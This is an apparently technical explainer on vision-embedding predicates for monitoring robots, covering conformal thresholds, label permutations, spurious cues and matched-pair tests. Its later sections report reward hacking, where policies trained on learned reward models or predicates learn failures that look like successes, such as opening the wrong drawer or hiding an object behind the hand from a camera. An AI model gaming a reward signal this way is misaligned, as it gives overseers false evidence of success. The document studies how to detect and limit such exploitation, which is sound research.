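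Requiring an order is just as effective, but it changes the task, because a run that visits the door first would now fail. Adding a separate verdict for "pickaxe, then door" gives the same information while still allowing either order. A separate ordered verdict would also help with embedding predicates. If someone mixes up the reference images for goals A and B, the verdict on "reach A and reach B" is still right, but the verdict on "reach A, then B" is wrong for many runs.

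These counts assume that the data include every kind of run. Suppose the order is fixed, but every recorded run starts on an empty cell and then visits the pickaxe, the lava and the door in the right order. A network that outputs "pickaxe" on every empty cell and "empty" at the pickaxe would still get every verdict right, including those given after each step. A single run that skips the pickaxe would be enough to reveal the error.

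They also assume that the network always labels the same kind of cell the same way. A predicate that also receives earlier frames could label the first of the three places it reaches "pickaxe", the second "lava" and the third "door", whatever they really are. No fixed mapping describes this, so it isn't included in the count of 24. Marconato and colleagues illustrate how much the network's input matters with the task of determining whether two handwritten bits differ. If the network processes both bits together, 16 mappings fit the verdicts. If it processes each bit separately in the same way, only two fit, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

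A few labels are usually enough to tell a shortcut from ordinary errors. If a predicate is right on 90% of pickaxe images and its errors are independent, it will get all five images in a test wrong only once in 100,000 tests, while a network with rotated names will do so almost every time. The five images should come from different runs to keep the errors close to independent. If the names are only permuted, the engineer can rename the outputs without retraining. Renaming can't repair a network that outputs "empty" for both the gem and the empty cell, because its output doesn't distinguish them.

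## Can a threshold guarantee that events are not missed?

Even a predicate with the right meaning misses events if its threshold is too strict. At the threshold with the best F1, the simulated car's goal predicate missed about one in six of the frames where the car was at the goal. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also test a threshold from split conformal prediction, which uses labelled runs to limit how many future runs contain a miss.

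### From calibration runs to a threshold

The engineer picks an error level α, such as 0.1, and collects n labelled calibration runs that played no part in training the encoder or choosing the reference images. Each run must contain at least one frame on which the property is true. The threshold then takes four steps:

1. In each run, take the largest distance to the reference images among the frames labelled true. This is the run's score, and any smaller threshold would miss at least one true frame in that run.
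2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold ε.

If the true frames of a run have distances of 0.22, 0.28 and 0.31, the run's score is 0.31. A false frame at 0.29 doesn't change the score, because the procedure ignores false frames.

For α = 0.1 and n = 40 runs, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 36.9, which rounds up to k = 37, so the threshold is the 37th smallest score. Up to three calibration runs can still contain a missed frame. With 10 runs, k is 10 and the threshold is the largest score. With eight runs, k is 9, but there are only eight scores, so only an infinite threshold has the guarantee. A finite threshold therefore requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01.

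Software can hide this limit by capping k at n. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with this cap. The cap does no harm in the paper's experiments, which have at least 1,000 calibration runs. But with five runs, the formula would return the largest score, which guarantees only 5/6, or 83%, instead of 90%.

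### The proof by ranking

The theorem states that if the calibration runs and a new run are exchangeable, then

P(the predicate detects every true frame of the new run) ≥ 1 − α

The n + 1 runs are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely, so each run is equally likely to be the new one. Independent runs of the same robot under the same conditions are exchangeable.

To prove this, we score the new run the same way as the others. Its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. If there are no ties, it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how k was chosen. Ties can only raise this probability. Whenever the new score is among the k smallest, it is at most ε, so all true frames of the run lie within the threshold.

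The proof compares whole runs, so it requires no assumption about the encoder or about how errors cluster within a run. Frames from the same video are correlated, which is why *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also calibrates its failure detector on full trajectories. So if an arm holds an object throughout every run, the verdict on "always holding" is right with probability at least 90%, whether misses are independent or come in bursts.

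For "eventually at the goal", which needs only one true frame, an engineer can instead score each run by the smallest distance among its true frames. This gives a stricter threshold and fewer false alarms. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) offers a guarantee of this kind for warning systems. At most a fraction ε of unsafe situations occur without an alert, and calibration can take as few as 1/ε examples.

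### How much one calibration set can vary

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new runs, but an engineer usually has only one calibration set. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, note that the true share of runs without a miss varies between calibration sets and follows a Beta distribution if the scores are independent and continuous. Its parameters are k and n + 1 − k, which gives these values for α = 0.1:

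| Calibration runs | Threshold | Runs without a miss, on average | Share that 95% of calibration sets reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest score | 90.0% | 72% |
| 10 | Largest score | 90.9% | 74% |
| 40 | 37th score | 90.2% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 901st score | 90.0% | 88% |

With 40 runs, about 42% of calibration sets produce a threshold that falls short of 90%. A looser threshold can make this unlikely. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an algorithm by Tong and co-authors that picks a score high enough to keep the error below the chosen level with high probability. If the threshold is the largest of n scores, the probability of falling short of 90% is 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 29 runs. With 40 runs, an engineer who wants 95% confidence must use the largest score instead of the 37th.

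### A predicate that is always true satisfies the theorem

The theorem doesn't mention precision. A predicate that is always true detects every true frame of every run, so it satisfies the guarantee perfectly.

With a useless encoder, the threshold produces a predicate that is almost always true. Suppose each run has 50 true frames and every distance is an independent draw from one distribution, whether the property is true or false. For all 50 true frames to lie within the threshold in 90% of runs, the threshold must be high enough to include 0.9^(1/50), or 99.8%, of all distances. The predicate is then true on 99.8% of frames. Because the guarantee holds for every encoder, a bad encoder can be identified only by its false alarms.

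The guarantee also applies to runs overall, not to each kind of run. If 5% of runs take place at night and the predicate misses frames in all of them, it can still meet the 90% target. Calibrating separately on night runs solves this but requires at least nine of them. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports a similar problem when checking whether portraits meet the rules for travel documents. Thresholds calibrated on all images together failed for whichever answer was rarer.

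Including runs without the event would weaken the guarantee even more. Suppose only four of 40 calibration runs contain a visit to the goal, and the other 36 count as having a score of minus infinity. The 37th-smallest score, which sets the threshold, is then the smallest of the four real ones, and the predicate could miss frames in almost every run with a visit. Leaving out the 36 runs is correct, but the remaining four are too few for α = 0.1.

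Wrong labels affect the threshold directly because the guarantee covers frames *labelled* true. The score is the largest distance in a run, so a single wrong label can determine it. If the "holding" labels start two frames early in every run, those frames show an open hand and will often be the farthest from the reference images. The threshold then rises until the predicate accepts open hands. A labelling error that hardly changes timestep agreement can therefore greatly reduce precision.

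The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change after calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as reasons the guarantee may not apply to a deployed robot.

### Recall fell for three of four predicates

Kapoor and colleagues chose the conformal threshold to favour recall, but it did so for only one of the four predicates with published scores:

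| Predicate | Recall, best-F1 threshold | Recall, conformal | Precision, best-F1 threshold | Precision, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: reach the goal | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Car: avoid the obstacle zone | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Arm: grasp | 0.999 | 0.883 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Arm: place | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.901 | 0.926 |

The paper discusses only the first row and concludes that the conformal threshold "prioritizes high recall". In the other three rows, the conformal threshold must be stricter than the one with the best F1.

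This can happen because the conformal rule accepts misses in up to 10% of runs, even when avoiding them would add very few false positives. The F1 search takes both misses and false positives into account. For "grasp", which is true on roughly 88% of frames, moving from the conformal threshold to the looser best-F1 threshold adds about 100 true positives per 1,000 frames and only about seven false positives, so F1 rises. For "reach", which is rarely true, loosening the threshold adds about as many false positives as true ones, so the search stops earlier.

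Every threshold above ε also has the guarantee, because it detects everything that ε detects. An engineer can therefore compute both thresholds and use the larger one, which would give recall of 0.93, 0.94, 0.999 and 1.000 for these four predicates.

The theorem concerns the share of runs without any miss, which the published scores don't directly measure. If the 24 test runs of the arm have about equally many true frames, a recall of 0.883 for "grasp" means that at least three of them contain a miss. Three would be compatible with α = 0.1, given how much calibration sets vary. But recall could be the same if the predicate missed a few frames in every run. An evaluation of a conformal threshold should therefore count the runs in which the predicate detected every true frame.

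### Guarantees for whole formulas

*Learning Temporal Logic Predicates from Data with Statistical Guarantees* (Soroka, Sinha and Lall, 2025) applies conformal prediction to an entire temporal formula. The system combines building blocks such as "eventually in box 3", using "and", "or" and "not", to find a formula that describes a set of recorded runs. From an incomplete observation of a run, it predicts an interval for the formula's margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula. A conformal step then adjusts the interval so that it contains the true margin with probability at least 1 − α. If the intervals lie entirely above zero, the formula is true of a new run with at least that probability.

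In the 2024 preprint, Soroka and colleagues tested this on 1,600 simulated paths that pass through box 3, 4 or 5 and avoid boxes 1 and 2. With α = 0.1, the true margin fell outside the interval in 10.1% of new runs on average, compared with 15.0% before the conformal step.

Formulas that were always true or always false could satisfy the guarantee just as easily. When the researchers removed a penalty for formulas that can be logically simplified, 68% of the resulting formulas were of this kind, and the error rate was still 10.0%. With the penalty, none of the formulas were of this kind.

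Some of the remaining formulas are true of the data but would make poor safety rules. One example in the paper is equivalent to "a run that visits box 2 must also visit box 3 and must not visit box 4". Every recorded path satisfies it, because none visits box 2. A planner following it could still drive through box 1, which the formula doesn't mention, or through box 2 on the way to box 3.

The search also can't find an order of events, such as "box 3, then box 4", unless an engineer supplies it as a building block. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) instead makes the conformal step differentiable, so that it can be part of training the formula.

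### Limiting false alarms as well

A better distance can reduce false alarms without weakening the guarantee. Feldman and colleagues built a warning system for a simulated quadcopter from 25 flights that ended in a collision. It raises an alert when the current state is close enough to one of the 25 recorded collision states. Using the distance to the nearest collision state minus the distance to the nearest safe state reduced false alarms without changing the limit on missed collisions. They also prove that the same 25 examples can be used for calibration if each one's score is its distance to the nearest of the others. An embedding predicate with few reference images could use the same method.

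Other monitors guarantee a limit on false alarms instead of misses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* calibrates on successful runs, so that the probability of any false alarm during a new successful run is at most the chosen level. The rounding in the formula for k matters here too. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain 90% point of the calibration scores for α = 0.1 and notes that the resulting error level is approximate. With 10 calibration runs, the 90% point would typically be the ninth-lowest score, and up to 2/11, or 18%, of normal runs would raise an alarm.

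To limit both kinds of error, an embedding predicate generally needs two thresholds and a third answer, "unsure". The upper threshold is the ε from before. To set the lower one, the engineer finds the smallest distance among the *false* frames of each run. With 40 runs and α = 0.1, the lower threshold is the fourth smallest of these distances. The predicate answers "true" below the lower threshold, "false" above the upper one and "unsure" in between. Each kind of error then occurs in at most 10% of runs on average. However, a predicate that always answers "unsure" also satisfies both guarantees, so a useful predicate must also keep the share of unsure answers low. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) studies how to minimize that share while limiting both error rates. In the travel-document experiments, thresholds tuned directly on the calibration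 data did as well as the conformal ones or better at similar rates of abstention, but they had no guarantee for each class.

Hoxha and colleagues' monitor outputs either "safe" or "uncertain", and its results depend heavily on whether the 90% guarantee applies to one random timestep per run or to the whole run. In one test on real driving data, a safety condition held at 96% of timesteps. With the single-timestep guarantee, the monitor certified 85% of timesteps as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were right. But the wrong ones covered 32% of all *unsafe* timesteps. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the wrong certificates make up only about 1.3% of all timesteps. With the whole-run guarantee, like the one for embedding predicates, the monitor issued no wrong certificates but certified only 52% of timesteps.

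### Thresholds that move after deployment

When conditions change, a threshold can adapt. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, monitor robots for signs that a run is about to fail. After each successful run, they update the alarm threshold τ by

τ ← τ + η(a − α)

where a is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet run lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance when one successful run in ten has a false alarm. After N successes, the overall false-alarm rate is within 21/N of the target, however conditions have changed. That is two percentage points after 1,000 successes, but 21 points after 100.

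As Jadhav and colleagues point out, the bound doesn't guarantee that a monitor detects failures. Even a monitor with random scores would meet it. In their tests on recorded runs of real robot arms, the original monitor performed close to chance after a switch to a new task or a new version of the robot's control model, with a 0.54 probability of scoring a failed run above a successful one. Moving the threshold can't improve that probability because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Refitting the last layer of the monitor's network after every run raised the probability to 0.66, which is still far from reliable.

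Adapting the threshold without labels is riskier because it then rises after correct alarms as well as false ones. In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) calculates how many extra alarms a fault can cause when the same update runs at every step. If a fault suddenly and permanently raises all scores by δ, it causes about δ/η extra alarms in total. For δ = 0.5 and η = 0.05, that is about ten, after which the alarm rate returns to its target even though the fault continues. A fault that raises the scores by 0.0005 per step increases the alarm rate only from 10% to 11%, however large the total rise in scores becomes.

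Labelling a few runs under the new conditions avoids this problem. Nine runs that contain the event are enough to set a new conformal threshold at α = 0.1. With so few runs, however, one calibration set in 20 would give a threshold that misses the event in more than 28% of the runs where it occurs.

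## Does the predicate follow the property itself or something that accompanies it?

A threshold sets how closely an image must resemble the reference images, but not which features must be similar. A robot arm opens its fingers to release a block into a box, so in most recordings open fingers and a released block appear together. A predicate for "the block is released in the box" can therefore match the labels by detecting open fingers and ignoring the block.

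Suppose an evaluator tests such a predicate on the last image of 1,000 runs:

| | Fingers open | Fingers closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Block released in the box** | 480 runs, 480 right | 20 runs, 0 right |
| **Block not released in the box** | 30 runs, 1 right | 470 runs, 469 right |

In 20 runs the arm closed its empty fingers after letting go, and in another 30 it dropped the block on the table. Agreement is 95% overall but 2% in these 50 runs. The usual measures don't reveal the problem, since the base rate is 50%, F1 and balanced accuracy are both 0.95, and kappa is 0.90. It appears only when agreement is broken down by cell, and the average over the four cells is 51%.

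More runs of the same kind wouldn't help. A predicate that follows only the fingers agrees with the ground truth in the runs where fingers and block match, so 100,000 runs would only give a more precise estimate of 95%. A predicate that follows the block and makes random mistakes on 5% of images would score the same. If fingers and block always match in the test data, a perfect finger detector and a perfect block detector give identical answers on every image. If they differ in one run in 1,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of recording at least one such case, though a person can set up the same scene by hand.

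### Changing one thing at a time

A matched pair is two images of the same scene that differ in one respect. One kind of pair changes only the property, for example by taking the block out of the box while the fingers stay open. The other changes only the cue, by closing the fingers while the block stays in the box.

| Predicate | Block removed, fingers stay open | Fingers closed, block stays |
|---|---|---|
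| Follows the block | Changes to false | Stays true |
| Follows the fingers | Stays true | Changes to false |
| Always true | Stays true | Stays true |

The first row shows the correct behaviour. A constant predicate passes every test that changes only the cue, so an evaluator needs pairs that change only the cue and pairs that change only the property, both from several scenes.

If a model takes its question in words, an evaluator can change the question while keeping the same video. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with Robometer, a model that scores robot videos against a written instruction. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that had opened the middle one.

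They also changed only the cue. In a simulator, they took runs in which the robot had opened the wrong drawer, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the images again. Robometer's mean score for these runs fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while its score for successful runs hardly changed (0.64 to 0.61). Most of the score for opening the wrong drawer had therefore come from that drawer's movement.

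Artificial changes can introduce cues of their own. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) does not edit labels to create failures, because a detector trained on such failures learns the editing rule instead of the signs of a real failure. Digitally erasing a block from an image could cause a similar problem, so physically removing the block is safer.

Rare combinations are also useful for training. *PAKT* (2026) collected about 3,000 negative and 1,500 positive images for each task in a set that includes inserting a memory module into a slot. The negatives deliberately included near misses, such as half-inserted modules and modules touching the wrong slot. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that models that score a robot's progress often gave moderate scores when objects were close or aligned but the task wasn't complete. An evaluator should keep some near misses out of the training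 set, or the test will only cover cases the predicate has already learned.

### How far apart the encoder places the states

A calculation shows when an embedding predicate will follow the cue more than the property. Suppose the only reference image shows a released block and open fingers. Suppose also that removing the block moves the embedding by a distance B, closing the fingers moves it by a distance F, and the two changes are at right angles.

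| Block released | Fingers open | Distance to the reference | If B = 1 and F = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | B | 1 |
| Yes | No | F | 3 |
| No | No | √(B² + F²) | 3.2 |

A threshold can separate released from unreleased blocks only if F is smaller than B. Here F is larger, perhaps because the fingers take up more of the image than the block. No threshold therefore gets all four cases right, and a threshold of 2 gives a predicate that follows the fingers.

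A second reference image, showing a released block and closed fingers, solves this if the predicate uses the nearest reference. Both released cases then have a distance of 0, and both unreleased cases have a distance of 1. In practice, lighting and camera position also move the embedding, and B has to exceed their effect too.

Kapoor and colleagues name this separation as one of the two main limits of their method. Their comparison across three simulated environments fits that view. One baseline, PCA-kmeans, groups the embeddings of successful runs into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. The other, logpZO, estimates how unusual an embedding is compared with those of successful runs. The F1 scores were:

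| Method | Stacking | Sorting | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding predicates | 0.897 | 0.593 | 0.961 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.852 | 0.585 | 0.815 |
| logpZO | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.992 |

All three methods did worst on sorting, where the robot pushes blocks into boxes of the same colour. For each method, the gap between sorting and its next-worst environment is at least 0.23, which is larger than the gap between any two methods in the same environment. This suggests that the embeddings matter more than the method. Sorting may be hardest because a block in the wrong box looks much like a block in the right one.

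The evidence is indirect, though, because the tasks differ in other ways and F1 depends on the base rate. If the property in the sorting task were true in more than 42% of cases, always predicting "true" would give an F1 above 0.593. A better test would compare encoders on the same task. For the real robot, Kapoor and colleagues chose an encoder trained on the same collection of recordings and say that it separates states better than a general-purpose one. Their "release" predicate still couldn't distinguish an open gripper before a grasp from one after a release.

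### New objects and backgrounds

A trained classifier can give more weight to the small part of an embedding that carries the property. Wang and colleagues, whose system UniPred trains such classifiers, illustrate this with four images, three of an empty robot hand and one of a hand holding a towel. The towel image isn't clearly separate from the others in a two-dimensional plot of the original features, but it is after two rounds of training and revision. The original features therefore contained the difference, although the distances between them didn't show it clearly.

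A network trained on 20 demonstrations can also learn to rely on incidental features, such as the tablecloth. Wang and colleagues tested two predicates, "in the box" and "hand empty", using 100 real images per predicate with new objects and backgrounds. Half of the images were positive, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The original classifiers had limited robustness, especially for "hand empty". The researchers then trained them on altered copies of the same demonstrations, which provided 20 times as many images without any new labelling. Accuracy reached 97% for "in the box" and 88% for "hand empty".

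With 100 images, the second figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Such copies can only break the link with cues that the alterations change. If the arm is raised in every demonstration with an empty hand, changing the colours and background won't separate the raised arm from the empty hand.

Unfamiliar states also limited UniPred on the real robot. On a scale where 1 means success at the first attempt on every task, it scored 0.78 for clearing a table and 0.87 for retrieving objects from clutter. A person choosing the robot's actions, with the same perception system and controllers, scored 0.87 and 0.95. Wang and colleagues attribute UniPred's remaining failures mainly to wrong predicate values in states outside the training data.

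### When a policy trains on the predicate

Matched pairs and new scenes test a predicate on images that the evaluator chose. But if a robot's policy, the program that selects its actions, is rewarded whenever the predicate is true, training changes which images occur. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot hand from one camera angle and judged whether it was holding an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to grasp it, although a second camera would have shown that it did not.

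In theory, a common training method that penalises large changes to the policy gives each run the new probability

p_new ∝ p_old × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", every run that the predicate accepts becomes more likely by the same factor relative to the rest. Suppose the predicate accepts all successes and a few failures:

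| | Before training | Accepted runs 10 times as likely | Only accepted runs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, accepted | 20% | 62% | 80% |
| Failure, accepted | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Failure, rejected | 75% | 23% | 0% |
| Agreement | 95% | 85% | 80% |
| Share of failures accepted | 6% | 40% | 100% |

The predicate still returns the same output for each image, but the 95% figure no longer applies because the mix of runs has changed. Choosing between finished policies by the predicate's output can have a similar effect, because it favours policies whose failures look like successes.

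Results in real training can be worse than those in the table, since a policy also learns new behaviour and a false success may be easier to learn than a real one. They can also be better, because a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach whatever triggers it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checks in training. Some triggers are very easy to reach. In one case from the review, 88% of the false positives were empty answers, and training collapsed in five of ten attempts.

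### Wrong drawers and wrong blocks

Luo and colleagues measured this effect with robots. They trained policies on Robometer's estimated probability of success and on RoboReward-8B, a similar model from *RoboReward* (2026). As a control, they trained others on the simulator's true measure of completion. The table shows how often the robot failed by acting on the wrong object:

| Test | Reward model | Before training | After training on the model | After training on the true outcome |
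|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 14% | 25% | 16% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 14% | 26% | 16% |
| Drawer, other starting policy | Robometer | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Stacking, one arrangement | Robometer | 20% | 69% | 0% |
| Drawer, real robot | Robometer | 8% | 24% | 10% |

In the first drawer test, the success rate also rose, from 17% to 27%, so an engineer who monitored only success would have seen an improvement. But wrong-drawer runs rose from 17% to 34% of all failures. On a related set of drawer runs, Robometer's success test accepted 89% of such failures. If that rate held here, these runs alone would have raised the false-positive rate from about 15% to 31%.

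Robometer had looked accurate before training. The area under its ROC curve, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.850. Against wrong-drawer failures it was only 0.539, but these made up 17% of the failures:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The other 83% were mostly runs in which the robot made little progress, which are easy to recognise.

The same breakdown can give a warning before training. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy once, label the outcomes and compare mean scores. If wrong-object failures score higher than the runs they would replace, training should make these failures more common. This prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made it beforehand in seven. For stacking, it correctly identified the only one of three arrangements in which these failures increased. The check needs 120 to 512 labelled runs,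 whereas one training run produces 5,040.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, report a more extreme case. They used a vision-language model to classify whether a robot had finished its task. On clips from demonstrations of one task, picking up and placing a can, the model's false-positive rate was 26.1%. They then trained a policy for another task, fitting a nut onto a peg, on the model's outputs alone. The predicted reward rose but the policy never succeeded, so every success the model detected during that training was a false positive.

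Researchers disagree about how well tests on recorded runs predict such outcomes. *RoboReward* trained policies for three simulated tasks and concludes that accuracy on held-out recordings is an effective signal. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared 15 combinations of reward model and task on a real robot. They found a correlation of 0.24 between how well the reward model detected success in recordings and the trained policy's success. With only 15 data points, the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong.

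The recordings revealed the worst reward, Robometer. In a cup-stacking task, it predicted about 50% progress before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups in the scene were already stacked. Training the policy on this reward reduced its success rate from 45% to 5%.

### Labelling what the trained policy does

The obvious remedy is to label runs from the trained policy and retrain the predicate on them. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer runs. Of these, 288 came from policies at earlier stages of development, including some trained on the learned reward. On 20,992 later runs, the classifier ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure 86% of the time, compared with 37% for Robometer. Training a policy on this classifier raised success without raising wrong-drawer failures.

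The simulator supplied those labels automatically. On a real robot, a person would have to watch videos of the runs to label them. At one minute per run, this would take about six and a half hours for 384 runs and 84 hours for all 5,040 runs of one training session. The new policy may then find a different mistake, which would require another round. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that a classifier with up to 95% precision before training can still make many errors once the robot is learning. It addresses this by retraining the classifier during training, every time a person corrects an answer.

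More labels don't always improve the result. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues retrained Robometer on runs from the initial policy. Ten runs per task improved it as much as five that a person had recorded by guiding the arm (four failures and one success), each of which cost about twice as much to collect. With 20 runs per task, it performed worse than it had without retraining. They also trained longer when they had more data, so the extra runs may not be the cause.

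Gumbsch and colleagues use three demonstrations, rather than labelled policy runs, to search for a better wording of the question before training begins. For the can task, this cut the false-positive rate from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of true successes that the model recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. The search weights false positives 100 times as heavily as misses, so a question that always produces "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01.

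These rates come from the same clips that guided the search. The clips are successful demonstrations cut off at different points, so they include unfinished attempts but no dropped cans. Still, policies trained with the new questions did consistently better, and on a real robot one matched a policy trained on true outcomes. Some questions worked for odd reasons. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model saw it as red next to the gripper. That question might stop working under different lighting.

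### Cues that nobody thought to test

No finite set of contrasts can rule out every cue. Suppose a scene has 20 features that can each be present or absent, such as open fingers or a lamp that is on. Testing each feature separately takes 20 kinds of matched pair, but there are 190 combinations of two features and over a million combinations of all 20. A predicate might be wrongly true only when the fingers are open and the arm is above the box. It would pass a test that changed one of these features while the other was absent. The check by Luo and colleagues has a similar limit, because someone has to define "wrong-object failure" before the check can detect it.

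An evaluator can label runs from the finished policy without a list of cues. If the evaluator draws 59 runs at random from those the predicate accepts, and all 59 are real successes, then at least 95% of the accepted runs are real successes, with 95% confidence. The sample covers every cue the policy exploits, including those nobody has identified, in proportion to how often each occurs. The result applies only to that policy under those conditions, so further training on the predicate would require a new sample.
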